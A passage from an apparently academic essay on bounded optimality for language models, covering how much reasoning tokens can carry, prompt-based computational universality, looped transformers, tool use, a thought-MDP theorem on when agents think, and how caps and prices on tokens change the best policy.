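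This limits how much each step can contribute. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of V conveys at most log₂ V bits, or about 16.6 bits for 100,000 tokens. A vector at the top of the network with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each occupies 65,536 bits. The next pass can read the old vectors layer by layer, but a result from the top layer reaches the bottom layer only through the choice of token. If the software draws the token at random, part of the 16.6 bits reflects the random draw and not the network's computation.

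One token can hold at most about 16.6 bits, which is plenty for some tasks. A running product in A5, for example, is one of 60 elements and takes 5.9 bits. But a 200-digit intermediate result needs at least 40 tokens, even if the model uses its vocabulary perfectly. A chain of 10,000 tokens can hold at most about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes, all of which stays available to later passes until the software removes something.

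### Prompts as programs

The table lists the weights as the program at every boundary, but a prompt can also act as a program. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) construct a single transformer that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. Its weights never change, and the same prompt for a function works for every input.

The prompt is a list of instructions for a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. An instruction can move a head one cell, write a digit, halt the machine, or jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a particular digit. The transformer executes the list by writing a chain of thought that records what it does. A move or a write takes one token. For a jump, the chain gives the distance as a row of plus or minus signs, so that later passes can work out which instruction comes next. The system uses 23 different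 tokens.

Qiu and colleagues encode an input as a record of the moves and writes that would have put it on the first tape, followed by a jump back to the first instruction. The network can process this record as though it were the beginning of its own chain, because each new token depends only on the string so far, and nothing in the string marks who wrote each part. The same token can be part of a percept or part of the internal state, depending on whether the user or the model wrote it.

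A model could also write a procedure into its own chain and then follow it. The early part of the chain would then serve as a program for the later part, much as a conventional computer keeps instructions and data in the same memory. The weights determine which procedure the model writes and how the model carries it out. Agent(l, M_T) therefore already includes both, and a designer who chooses weights does not need to add a second program to the definition. However, good weights for M_T may work partly as an interpreter.

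Qiu and colleagues chose their transformer's weights by hand. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, without changing its weights. They used a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, which they converted from a small universal Turing machine. A Lag system is a model of computation from the 1960s that treats a string as a queue. At each step it reads the first few symbols, appends one or two symbols to the end according to a fixed rule, and deletes the first symbol.

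They put all the rules into a system prompt. On each call, Gemini received this prompt and the next two symbols of the queue, and had to produce the symbols to append. With random sampling turned off, it applied all 2,027 rules correctly. Checking each rule once is enough for the proof because the model's input always consists of only the system prompt and one pair of symbols.

The result depends heavily on the software around the model. Ordinary decoding adds each token directly after the text the model has just read. Here the software appends the output to the end of a queue that may be far longer than the context window, and moves the window forward by one symbol. The queue can grow only because 16 of the rules append two symbols instead of one, and without that growth the system could not imitate every Turing machine. A full description of M_T therefore includes the network, the budget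 and the loop, including where the loop puts new tokens and which old ones the model can still read.

Schuurmans and colleagues also show that the network hardly matters for universality, since a plain table that looks up each pair of symbols and returns the next one or two is also universal with the same decoding procedure. Imitating a Turing machine this way is extremely slow. With a queue of 100 symbols, moving the machine's head one cell to the left takes 200 calls to the model, and one cell to the right takes 980,400. A prompted model's universality therefore shows very little about what it can do within a realistic token budget.

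For a customer who can choose only the prompt, the architecture is the trained network plus the loop, and L_M is the set of prompts that fit in the context window. The customer's optimisation problem has a different bounded-optimal program from that of the company that chooses the weights.

### Moving steps into hidden loops

The second difficulty is that a designer can move part of a chain of thought out of the text. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it writes a token, so it can do extra serial computation in its hidden vectors. Researchers call this latent reasoning. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) shows how to replace written tokens with loops while keeping the computation the same.

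The construction starts from a chain that imitates a Turing machine using several queues, with one token per step of the queue machine. The looped version carries out L of these steps in L runs of the block and then writes one token. With L = 3, for example, the chain might show the machine's state after steps 6, 9 and 12. The model computes steps 7 and 8 while producing a single token and never writes them down.

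The main obstacle is giving each run of the block access to its inputs. In this design, the second run at one position can read only what the second run cached at earlier positions. Zhou and Lu choose the queue lengths so that every symbol is in the cache of the run that will need it. In their example with L = 3, a queue holds seven symbols, and each run always reads from two positions back.

Suppose a Turing machine takes t steps and uses a million cells of memory. One version of the construction then requires the following resources, ignoring constant factors.

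| Resource | One run per token | 1,000 runs per token |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 1,000 t | t |
| Visible window | 1,000,000 positions | 1,000 positions |
| Runs of the block, one after another | 1,000 t | 1,000 t |
| Cached entries | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Looping L times thus replaces some written tokens with hidden computation. This divides the number of tokens and the length of the window by L, but doesn't reduce serial work or memory. Looping also can't replace an arbitrarily long chain, because the construction limits L to a root of the memory size, here the square root.

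The argument that the internal state is the token string has to change for such a machine, because the tokens in the visible window no longer determine what is in the cache. A cache entry can depend on text up to about L windows back. If the software has discarded that text, the cache is the only record of the steps between written tokens and has to count as part of the state. The start of the run is a bigger problem, because Zhou and Lu assume that someone has loaded the input directly into the cache. They don't prove that the network could fill the cache correctly by reading an ordinary prompt.

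A token budget alone is also not a good measure of serial work on a looped transformer. Generating T tokens takes T passes through a fixed stack of layers on a standard transformer, but T × L runs of the block on a looped one, so the budget has to include the loop count as well. The TC⁰ limit on M_0 assumes a fixed number of layers, so it doesn't apply if the loop count grows with the input length, even when the model writes only one token.

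Zhou and Lu prove their result by construction, without experiments. The tokens in the construction encode machine states, and the proof doesn't show that training would find the weights it requires. They conjecture that finding them may be difficult, because ordinary next-token training gives no direct guidance on the steps that the text leaves out.

Where the computation happens does not in itself matter for bounded optimality. Two machines that can produce the same answers at the same times have the same feasible set, whether their intermediate results are in text or in hidden vectors. The location matters only if the two differ in speed, or if someone values the text for its own sake.

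### Tools and outside memory

Calling a tool moves computation out of the text and into a separate program. A deterministic model that reads only strings of bounded length is a finite automaton, but giving it a memory it can read and write removes this limit. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that with such a memory and a suitable set of prompts, Google's Flan-U-PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, could imitate the same universal Turing machine that Gemini later did.

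A parser between the model and the memory interpreted the model's output and decided what to look up. Schuurmans and colleagues later counted this as a weakness, because the parser did some of the computing. Their own setup still stores the queue outside the model's context, but apart from recognising when to stop, the software only moves symbols along without interpreting them. This suggests one way to distinguish a tool from a decoding loop: only a tool does different things depending on what the text says.

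*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) compares models that reason only in text with models that can also run Python code. It gives two arguments that tools extend what a model can do. The first uses a random oracle, an imaginary function whose value on each new input is a random string of m bits. A model that can query the oracle gets the right string every time, while one that cannot has to guess and is right with probability 2^(−m).

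This gap comes from missing information rather than a lack of computing power. The text-only model has no access to the oracle's values, and a longer chain would not help it find them. Under the definition, this tool provides percepts. Real hash functions, which random oracles idealise, are different because a model that knows the procedure could in principle compute a hash without a tool, given a long enough chain.

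Lin and Xu's second argument is that a model with tools can do more within a fixed token budget. Checking numbers in words takes tokens in proportion to how many numbers there are, but a few dozen tokens of code can start a loop that checks ten million. They define a strategy as feasible under a budget B if the model can carry it out with at most B tokens, counting the prompt, the model's own text, and the tool's input and output. For any B, some problems are too large to work through in text but can be solved by a short program. A model with tools doesn't have to use them, so its feasible strategies also include all those of the text-only model.

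This version of feasibility is close to Russell and Subramanian's, with a token budget in place of a deadline. But Lin and Xu's claim that code takes a constant number of tokens holds only if the interpreter already has the data or a short formula can generate it. One of their examples is a system of 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, which a single call to a numerical library solves. If the system's million coefficients are in the prompt, they use up at least a million tokens before the model writes any code.

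Lin and Xu also tested models on competition mathematics. Given several attempts at each problem, the model with a Python interpreter did better than the text-only one, including on problems that required more insight than calculation.

If the interpreter is part of the machine, T no longer limits how much the machine can compute. The time and space bounds for chains of a given length assume that every step passes through the network, but a thirty-token program can run for a week in the interpreter. A machine with tools therefore needs separate limits on running time and memory. Without them, the bounded-optimal program for a hard calculation might write a few lines of code and wait for the result.

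### When is a token an action?

Russell and Subramanian don't discuss text that a program writes for itself, and none of the other works considered here offers a general rule for classifying it. One can infer a rule from their definition by looking at what the utility depends on. Let x be the prompt, c the chain of thought, a the answer, and U the utility of the result. The chain is purely internal state if

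U(x, c, a) = U(x, c′, a)

for every pair of chains c and c′. The chain can still affect the score by leading to a better or worse answer, but with the answer held fixed, its wording makes no difference. If the utility does depend on the wording, because someone grades the chain or acts on what it says, then its tokens are actions.

The architecture returns a new internal state and an action at every step, and one token can serve as both. Similarly, a pupil's working helps the pupil get to the answer, and if a teacher marks it, it is also part of what the pupil hands in.

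If only the final product matters, the chain from the model that multiplies elements of A5 in a private code is as good as a readable one, and both are internal state. If a student is using the chain to learn how to multiply these elements, the code makes it useless, so the tokens are actions and the two chains have different utilities. The tokens are also actions if a monitoring system reads the chain and stops the model when it finds something suspicious. Text that was only internal state in training can therefore become an action after release, without any change to the network.

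The rule also classifies tool calls. A sandboxed calculation affects the outcome only through the answer, so the call is internal state and the interpreter can count as part of the machine. A call that sends an email or deletes a file is an action because it changes the world regardless of the final answer. The results that tools return differ in where their information comes from. The output of a calculation follows from tokens already in the text, while a search result is a percept if it contains new information about the world.

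The rule makes the boundary depend on the utility function, which Russell and Subramanian place outside both the agent and its environment. This dependence is not a serious objection to the rule, because changing the utility does not change what the machine can compute. M_T writes and rereads the same tokens under either utility, but the utility determines which features of its behaviour count, and therefore which program is best. A utility that penalises each token is an intermediate case, since it depends on the length of the chain but not on its wording.

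### Does a universal machine make the architecture irrelevant?

Any two universal machines can imitate each other, which raises the question whether the choice of boundary matters at all. Under strict bounded optimality it does, because imitation takes time and an agent that acts too late may get nothing. But Russell and Subramanian thought the strict notion might be too demanding to allow many general results, and they defined a looser one, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal on M if there are constants k and n_0 such that

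V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**) for every program l′ and every n > n_0

Here **E** is a class of environments, n measures how complex an environment is, and V* is the lowest value a program gets in any environment of complexity n. The machine kM is M made k times faster, or given k times as much memory. The program l can be worse than its rivals on the same machine, as long as a fixed factor of extra speed would make up the difference. Complexity theorists likewise ignore constant factors when they call a sorting algorithm optimal. Russell and Subramanian speed up the machine, instead of giving the program more time, because many of the programs they have in mind control their own stopping time.

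Because of this slack, the designer may not need to know how long the agent will have before it must act. Russell and Subramanian build a universal program that runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and always has the best answer so far ready. For any deadline t, the first deadline in the series that is at least t is less than 2t, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than 4t together. So on a machine four times as fast, the universal program does at least as well by any deadline as any other program does on the original machine. If the individual programs are only asymptotically optimal, the factor of four is multiplied by their own constants.

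The definition compares programs on a single machine M, so we have to extend it to treat architectures in the same way. Let the rival program l′ run on another machine M′. If M can imitate M′ with a slowdown of at most k, then a program on kM can do as well as anything on M′ by imitating it. Two architectures that can imitate each other with a constant slowdown would then be interchangeable. The known slowdowns are as follows, where t is the number of steps or tokens being imitated.

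| Imitation | Known cost | Constant factor? |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer built for one Turing machine, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof | t tokens | Yes |
| One fixed transformer with the machine in its prompt, as in Qiu and colleagues | t log t tokens, or t for machines with two tapes | Only for two tapes |
| Gemini running a Lag system, as in Schuurmans and colleagues | Up to about s³ calls per step, for a queue of s symbols | No |
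| A Turing machine running a transformer's chain, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound | About t² + n² steps, apart from powers of log n | No |

The second row has a logarithm because a transformer built for one task can imitate a Turing machine with any number of tapes, while the single transformer is limited to two.

The last row is the main obstacle. Ignoring logarithms, a Turing machine needs about 100 million steps to simulate a chain of 10,000 tokens on a short prompt, so it would have to be 10,000 times faster to keep up. For a chain of 100,000 tokens it would have to be 100,000 times faster, so no constant k covers every length. But the quadratic step count is only an upper bound, and a faster simulation might exist.

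Much of this overhead comes from counting a forward pass as one step, although attention compares the newest token with all the earlier ones. If we count arithmetic operations instead of tokens, the Turing machine does roughly as much work as the transformer, apart from logarithmic factors. The transformer's advantage is that its hardware does many operations at once. The two architectures are therefore nearly interchangeable if the deadline limits total work, but not if it limits elapsed time.

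The difference between M_0 and M_T doesn't depend on the unit. Making M_0 k times faster gives the same answer sooner, and giving it k times as many layers keeps its depth constant. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no constant k is enough for M_0 to match M_T on long lists of elements of A5.

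## Which behaviour is optimal once reasoning tokens count as part of the machine?

Choosing weights for the extended machine M_T is a different optimisation problem from choosing them for the one-pass machine M_0. To isolate what the tokens change, we assume for now that the score depends only on the final answer, and that the model may first write up to T reasoning tokens with no penalty for the tokens or the delay.

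Russell and Subramanian call this arrangement a fixed deadline, meaning that an action has the same utility at any time before the deadline and no effect after it. In their simplest machine, each decision procedure has a known running time and quality, where quality is the expected reward for taking the action it recommends. They prove that the best program for a fixed deadline runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. In one of their examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With one second available, the best program does nothing. With 2 to 4 seconds it runs the first procedure, with 5 or 6 the second, and with 7 or more the third. A later deadline never makes the best program worse, but it can change which program is best. Both points carry over to reasoning tokens under certain conditions.

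### Larger budgets and larger feasible sets

Since delay doesn't matter here, each behaviour in a machine's feasible set is just a rule that says which answer follows which question. Suppose the designer can tell the decoding loop to end the chain at any length up to the budget. Then every behaviour that is feasible with T tokens is also feasible with T + 1, using the same weights and the same stopping point:

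Feasible(M_0) ⊆ Feasible(M_1) ⊆ Feasible(M_2) ⊆ …

Let B(T) be the highest score that any program reaches on M_T. The maximum over a set cannot fall when the set grows, so

B(0) ≤ B(1) ≤ B(2) ≤ …

The freedom to stop early matters because, if the loop forced every model to write exactly T tokens, a program that finished after ten would have to preserve its result through the remaining passes, and its weights might have no room for that. The inequality also applies only to the best program at each budget. A particular model may well do worse with more tokens, for example by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, in which case its designer can keep the lower cap.

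A larger feasible set raises the best score only if the new behaviours help with the tasks. For sums in Z60, which work like hours on a 60-hour clock, one pass is enough, so B(0) is already 1. If shallow circuits fail on A5 at every sufficiently large length, B(0) is close to 1/60 for long random lists of n elements of A5, while B(n + 1) is 1 because the model can write out the running products. The best score must therefore rise somewhere between 0 and n + 1 tokens. It does not rise with every token, since chains of logarithmic length stay inside TC⁰ and leave B(T) near 1/60.

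### Two programs for one set of weights

Reasoning tokens can raise the best possible score without changing which program is best, because the program that was best without them might also benefit most from them. An invented example shows how the best program can change. Half the questions ask for the product of 4 random elements of A5, and half ask for the product of 100. The weights have room for only one of two programs.

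Program G never writes a reasoning token. It correctly multiplies a list of 4 elements in a single forward pass, but guesses when the list has 100.

Program S starts from the identity and multiplies by one element per reasoning token, making a mistake with probability 0.001 each time. It then answers with its last product. If the budget runs out early, that product omits part of the list, so it is right 1 time in 60. With no tokens, S always answers with the identity, which is also right 1 time in 60.

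With a budget of 100 tokens, S gets the short lists right with probability 0.999⁴, or about 0.996, and the long ones with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905.

| Token budget | Score of G | Score of S | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.508 | 0.017 | G |
| 4 to 99 | 0.508 | 0.506 | G |
| 100 or more | 0.508 | 0.950 | S |

G is bounded-optimal on M_0, and S is bounded-optimal on M_100. Each is a poor choice on the other machine. The best score stays flat for the first 99 tokens and jumps at the hundredth, because S gains nothing on a long list until it reaches the end.

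The result does not depend on the exact numbers. Even if S got one multiplication in fifty wrong, it would score about 0.53 on M_100 and still beat G. At the original error rate, S beats G on M_100 as long as more than about 1 question in 220 has a long list.

The best program for M_100 is still worse than G on every short list, where G never makes a mistake. *Quick quiz*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two definitions of a rational agent that help explain this. One agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility, and the other always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. For an agent with unlimited computing power these are the same, because the best policy takes the best action in every situation. They can differ when an algorithm has to produce the policy and the algorithm's use of resources matters. In the example, one set of weights determines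 the answers to all lists, so the designer cannot install G for the short lists and S for the long ones.

If the weights had room for both, a hybrid program could answer short lists in one pass and write a chain for long ones. It would score 0.952 on M_100 and 0.508 on M_0, so it would be the best program on both machines. The conflict between the machines therefore comes from limited capacity. Training He, Fan and colleagues' small transformers for Z60 similarly produced one program that relied on the chain and another that worked without it, but this doesn't prove that no weights could have combined them.

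Russell and Subramanian expected optimal designs to remain fairly stable when a machine's speed or size changes moderately, except on machines so small that slight changes alter the best design. The two-program example is such a case, since slightly more room for weights would let the hybrid fit. Going from M_0 to M_T is also more than a moderate change, because the difference grows past any constant factor as lists get longer.

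The best program for a limited machine can also use a different method from the best program for a stronger one, rather than a cruder version of the same method. Icard (2014), in *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis*, gives an example from models of human judgement. An agent has to estimate a hidden quantity from one noisy reading. The full calculation combines the reading with what the agent knows about the quantity's distribution and about the noise, but for bell-shaped distributions the best estimate is *a* + *b* times the reading. Icard simulated an agent that learned the numbers *a* and *b* from experience and represented nothing else. After about 100,000 trials, it did as well as an agent that carried out the full calculation. Where training takes few resources, an agent adapted to this task doesn't need the full calculation. Similarly, G is not a shortened version of S, because it need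 not compute any of the running products that S would write down.

### The thought MDP

A theorem about reinforcement learning seems to contradict all this. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) study when an agent that learns from rewards, without a model of its environment, will come to think before it acts, and they prove that an optimal agent never thinks before acting.

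They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π determines which action the agent takes in each state. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

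A thought MDP adds a thought state τ and a set of thought actions. At each step the agent takes either an environment action or a thought action.

| Choice | Environment state | Thought state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment action a | Moves on from s | Stays at τ | r(s, a) |
| Thought action c | Stays at s | Changes from τ to τ′ | 0 |

The policy may depend on both s and τ. Its value v_π(s, τ) is the expected discounted sum of all future rewards when the agent starts from s and τ:

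v_π(s, τ) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

Hanna and Corrado make three assumptions. A thought action always leads to the same next thought state. No reward is negative, since otherwise the agent could think just to delay a penalty. From every state, the agent has some chance of reaching a positive reward.

In a language model, the thought state is the tokens so far that the grader doesn't evaluate, such as the text inside DeepSeek-R1's thinking block. The environment state is the question and the tokens that the grader does evaluate. Hanna and Corrado thus separate thoughts from actions in the same way as the test of whether the utility depends on a token's wording.

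Their proof that an optimal policy π* never thinks is short. Suppose that it does take a thought action in some pair (s, τ). Thinking brings no reward, so after some number k of thought actions the policy must arrive at a thought state τ̃ in which it acts. The delay discounts everything that follows:

v_π*(s, τ) = γ^k v_π*(s, τ̃)

Suppose we change the policy so that in (s, τ) it immediately takes the action it would have taken in (s, τ̃). The agent then receives the same rewards k steps sooner, which is strictly better, so π* was not optimal.

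The policy may need to copy more than one action. After the agent acts, its thought state is still τ, so its next choices may differ from those it would have made with τ̃. The policy can copy those choices too, so the conclusion still holds.

### When learning selects thinking

Reinforcement learning has produced thinking in language models, which is puzzling if thinking is never optimal. Hanna and Corrado's explanation is that thinking can be the best available improvement to an imperfect policy. Their example has ten environment states in a row with a goal at the right-hand end, two thought states, τ_0 and τ_1, and γ = 0.9. At first, the agent always walks away from the goal in τ_0 and towards it in τ_1.

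They then apply policy iteration, which repeatedly calculates the value of the current policy in every state and then switches each state to the action that looks best if the agent follows the old policy afterwards. After one round, the agent in τ_0 has learned to change its thought state to τ_1 and walk right. After four rounds, it walks directly to the goal from nearby states but still thinks first in distant ones. After ten rounds, it walks right from every state without thinking first.

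We can reconstruct why by assuming that reaching the goal is worth 1. Five steps from the goal in τ_0, stepping right is worth nothing at first, because the old policy would turn the agent around on the next step. Changing to τ_1 takes one step and is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. One step from the goal, stepping right is worth 1 and thinking only 0.9, so the agent acts immediately. In the next round, the agent no longer turns back from that state, so acting also becomes better two steps from the goal. If the policy stays the same when actions tie, the direct route extends back from the goal by one state per round.

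Hanna and Corrado's main theorem states the condition for thinking to appear. Suppose the current policy acts in (s, τ), and the improvement step switches it to a thought action that leads to τ′. The value of this thought action is γ v_π(s, τ′), and the improvement step selects it only if it beats every environment action, including the current one. Therefore

v_π(s, τ) < γ v_π(s, τ′) < v_π(s, τ′)

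The agent must already do better from thought state τ′ than from τ by enough to make up for the step lost to thinking. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, that means more than 11% better. By thinking, the agent therefore chooses among behaviours its policy already contains. If the improvement step selects several thought actions in a row, each must lead to a better thought state than the last, and the agent stops thinking when further improvement would no longer make up for the delay.

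To test whether language models meet this condition, Hanna and Corrado asked eleven open models to add five four-digit numbers. In one version, the prompt ended after the problem. In the other, they appended the correct partial sums, so that only the last addition remained. Accuracy was between 0 and 7.2% in the first version and between 28.5% and 96.1% in the second. The experiment shows that the models do better from a good thought state, but not that they would reach one on their own, because the researchers supplied the partial sums.

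### Why the proof fails on a bounded machine

The theorem that optimal agents never think relies on two conditions that are missing here, one of which is discounting. If reasoning tokens carry no penalty, γ is 1, and removing the thought actions from a policy leaves its value unchanged. The proof then shows only that some optimal policy never thinks, and other optimal policies may include any amount of thinking.

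The second problem is more serious. Hanna and Corrado do not discuss it, but it emerges when Russell and Subramanian's definition is applied to Hanna and Corrado's proof. The proof copies an action from (s, τ̃), where the agent has finished thinking, to (s, τ), where it has not started. This is always possible in an MDP, because a policy can be any function from states to actions, so the action in one state can be changed without affecting the others. A transformer has to compute its policy with a forward pass. In (s, τ̃) the input to that pass includes the finished chain, while in (s, τ) it contains only the question.

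Suppose S is given a list of 100 elements of A5. After it has written the 100 running products, its last pass only has to repeat the most recent one. The proof's improved policy gives the same answer with no chain, so it has to multiply all 100 elements in a single pass. The network could perhaps memorise the answer for one list, but there are about 10^178 lists of this length. To improve the policy as a whole, the network must match S's answers on nearly all of them, which means solving the word problem in one pass. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no network of constant depth and polynomial size can do this for long enough lists.

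The best policy that the proof describes may therefore lie outside the feasible set. Russell and Subramanian's objection to perfect rationality was the same.

On a bounded machine, the conclusion can even turn around. Suppose a program on M_T gets every long random list in A5 right, and let P be the share of these lists that it answers without any reasoning tokens. We can convert it into a one-pass procedure by running the network once, keeping the answer if there is one, and guessing otherwise. This procedure is right with probability

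P + (1 − P)/60

One pass cannot do noticeably better than 1/60 on such lists, under the same assumption about shallow circuits as before. P must therefore be close to zero, and a perfect program has to use reasoning tokens on almost every long list. This result holds only if those tokens reduce the reward very little or not at all. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 100 steps would shrink the reward to less than 0.00003 of its value, and guessing at once would be better.

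In the row of ten states, thinking disappears because the policy can eventually store the right move for every state in τ_0. With long lists in A5, thinking cannot disappear in this way, however long training continues, because the network cannot learn to produce the answer in one pass. The theorem still describes tasks where a direct answer is feasible. A large enough network could in principle do without the chain for sums in Z60, and even for the five-number additions on which the eleven models failed.

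An agent can also keep thinking when its task doesn't require it. In another of Hanna and Corrado's experiments, a small transformer controls an agent that has to visit the bottom right corner of a five-by-five grid and then the top left. Pretraining has taught the network to head for the first corner after it outputs the symbol A and for the second after B, although the symbols have no effect on the grid. When rewarded only for completing the whole task, the agent learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. These thought actions settled at about 15% of all steps. A policy without them should fit easily into one pass of the network per move, so the thinking here reflects the pretrained starting point and the point at which training stopped. An agent's continued thinking after training is therefore weak evidence that its task requires it.

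Hanna and Corrado leave the study of agents with limited capacity to future work. They suggest that thinking might be more useful to such agents, because an agent that cannot store every skill could use thoughts to adapt the skills it has to an unfamiliar task. This argument is about storage, so it would apply even to tasks with no serial steps. The limit on serial depth is a separate reason why thinking might be more useful to these agents.

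### Is every behaviour optimal for some machine?

G is optimal on one machine and S on another, so one might object that optimality relative to a machine is an empty notion. If a machine's only program answers every question with the identity, that program is bounded-optimal, even though it scores 1/60 on random lists in A5. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, considers triviality the most formidable challenge to any method based on optimality: "For any behavior whatsoever there will be some analysis on which it is optimal."

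The dispute is familiar from psychology. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2019) propose understanding human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. Psychologists cannot look up the mind's limits, so they often have to infer them from the behaviour they want to explain. If they can revise the assumed limits until the model fits, a good fit shows very little, because the mind may not have those limits.

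Icard replies that the task, the class of candidate programs and the costs must all be plausible for reasons other than the behaviour in question. Icard's *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2018) similarly calls for an independently motivated notion of rationality for agents with limited computing power.

It is easy to choose the wrong class of programs to compare, as Icard showed in the 2014 paper. Edward Vul and colleagues had argued that people who decide by imagining possible outcomes may do best to imagine only one, if each additional sample carries a penalty. But they compared only agents that always draw a fixed number of samples. Icard added an agent that first checks the penalty per sample and then decides how many to draw. Over 100,000 simulated runs, it averaged 68.5 points, against 67.4 for the best fixed agent, even after a penalty for the extra step. Similarly, S would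 no longer be optimal on M_100 if the weights could hold the hybrid program.

The free-token version of M_T corresponds to what Icard calls the panoramic approach, which fixes a class of feasible programs and ignores differences in the resources they use. Whether the analysis is trivial then depends on how we fix that class. We have better grounds for fixing it for a language model than psychologists have for a person. The model's developers choose the number of layers, the width, the numerical precision and the decoding loop before training begins, so they can specify M without looking at how the trained model behaves. Outsiders often lack these details for commercial models.

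The budget T has to be the cap that the loop imposes, not the number of tokens the model writes. Suppose a model may write 100 tokens but stops after 20 and gets the long lists wrong. Its weights determined where to stop, so the early stop belongs to the program. The model is therefore worse than S on M_100, even if it would be optimal on M_20. The same applies to G if it runs on a machine with 100 tokens available and uses none of them.

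The circularity objection also applies to limits that researchers infer from failures. One could explain GPT-5.2's failures at counting without internal reasoning by assuming that its effective bandwidth is smaller than its hardware suggests, and then call its performance optimal for that smaller machine. This argument is circular unless there is separate evidence for the smaller bandwidth, such as measurements inside the network.

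Once M, the task mix and the grading rule are fixed, finding one better set of weights for the same machine is enough to refute the claim that a program is bounded-optimal. For example, the transformers that needed a chain to add in Z60 were not optimal on M_0 if a network of the same design could do the sums in one pass. Confirming that a program is optimal is far harder, because it means ruling out every other setting of the weights, so in practice the definition is more useful for showing that a program is not optimal.

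Showing that a behaviour is optimal does not show that it is good. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts Lieder and Griffiths's approach as a method for studying the mind but denies that it sets a standard for how people ought to reason. With language models, the designer sets the standard by choosing what to reward. The claim of optimality is still conditional, as Icard says such claims are in general, because the program is best only given a particular measure of success and particular limits. The theory does not help the designer choose between grading rules, since each rule has its own bounded-optimal program.

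## How does a price on reasoning tokens change the optimum?

A rule that grades only the answer doesn't count the money, electricity and waiting time spent on the reasoning. Someone who has to spend them may prefer a model that is slightly less accurate but writes far fewer tokens. The machine M_T stays the same, but the best program for it may change. Russell and Subramanian prove results for three ways utility can depend on time, and each corresponds to a way people limit or charge for tokens.

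### Caps, prices and unforeseen cut-offs

| Time regime | Counterpart for tokens | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | A known cap of T tokens | The highest-quality procedure that fits |
| Fixed time cost | A price of c per token | The procedure with the highest q − ct |
| Stochastic deadline | A cut-off at an unpredictable point | In general, several procedures in order of increasing quality |

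The first row is the previous section's case of free tokens with a hard budget. In the second, each unit of time has a constant price c, so a procedure with quality q that takes time t has net value q − ct. The best program runs only the procedure with the highest net value, because running a second one adds to the total charge and can't give a better answer than the better of the two would give alone. Russell and Subramanian add that a constant price can only be an approximation, because utilities have a finite range and a charge that grows forever would exceed it.

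A price and a cap can favour different procedures. In the earlier example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, so each yields 0.1 per second. The slowest is best at any price below 0.1 per second, and doing nothing is best at any higher price. The 5-second procedure is best under a deadline of 5 or 6 seconds, but no price makes it better than both the 7-second procedure and doing nothing. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for matching reasoning effort to the question, describes the capped and priced problems as equivalent, but the equivalence holds in only one direction. Whatever is best at some price is also best under a cap equal to its own length, but the converse can fail, as it does for the 5-second procedure.

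With a stochastic deadline, the agent knows only how probable each deadline is. It runs its procedures in sequence, and when the deadline arrives it gives the best answer it has so far. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, and the agent runs all three procedures, the quickest first. They finish at 2, 7 and 14 seconds. With probability 0.5 the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds and the agent gets 0.2. With probability 0.3 it falls later and the agent gets 0.5. The third procedure never finishes, so the sequence is worth

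0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The 5-second procedure alone is also worth 0.25, because it finishes in time with probability 0.5. So the example illustrates the formula but doesn't show that preparing an early answer helps. Russell and Subramanian's simulated mail sorter does show this. It could choose from 40 neural networks, of which the slower ones read addresses more accurately, and it had to sort each letter before the next one arrived. When letters arrived at random, about six a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network. The sequence's performance also held up better as arrival times became more variable.

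These results assume that the agent gets a signal when the deadline arrives. A language model gets such a signal if the software closes its reasoning and makes it answer. If the software instead stops the model and returns nothing, the model has to choose its stopping point in advance. Russell and Subramanian don't cover this case, but it is easy to work out for the three procedures. Each is worth its quality times the probability that it finishes in time, which gives 0.16, 0.25 and 0.21. The agent should therefore run the 5-second procedure and act as soon as it finishes.

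Answering early is useful only if a partial chain leads to a better answer than no chain. A partial chain helped Qwen3-32B on AIME problems, but it does not help with a long product in A5.

### A break-even price for a long product

Program S from the previous section uses 100 tokens to multiply 100 random elements of A5 and is right with probability 0.905, against 1/60 for guessing. If a correct answer is worth 1, the chain is better than guessing when

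0.905 − 100c > 0.017

which means that a token must cost less than about 0.0089 of a correct answer. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the chain pays for itself if a correct answer is worth more than about a tenth of a cent.

The break-even price falls as the list grows, because the bill gets longer and mistakes accumulate.

| Elements in the list | Accuracy with a full chain | Break-even price per token |
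|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.0089 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.00035 |

At a price of 0.001, the best policy is to write the chain for lists of up to about 556 elements and guess on longer lists. The model can count the elements in one pass, so it can decide which to do before it writes anything.

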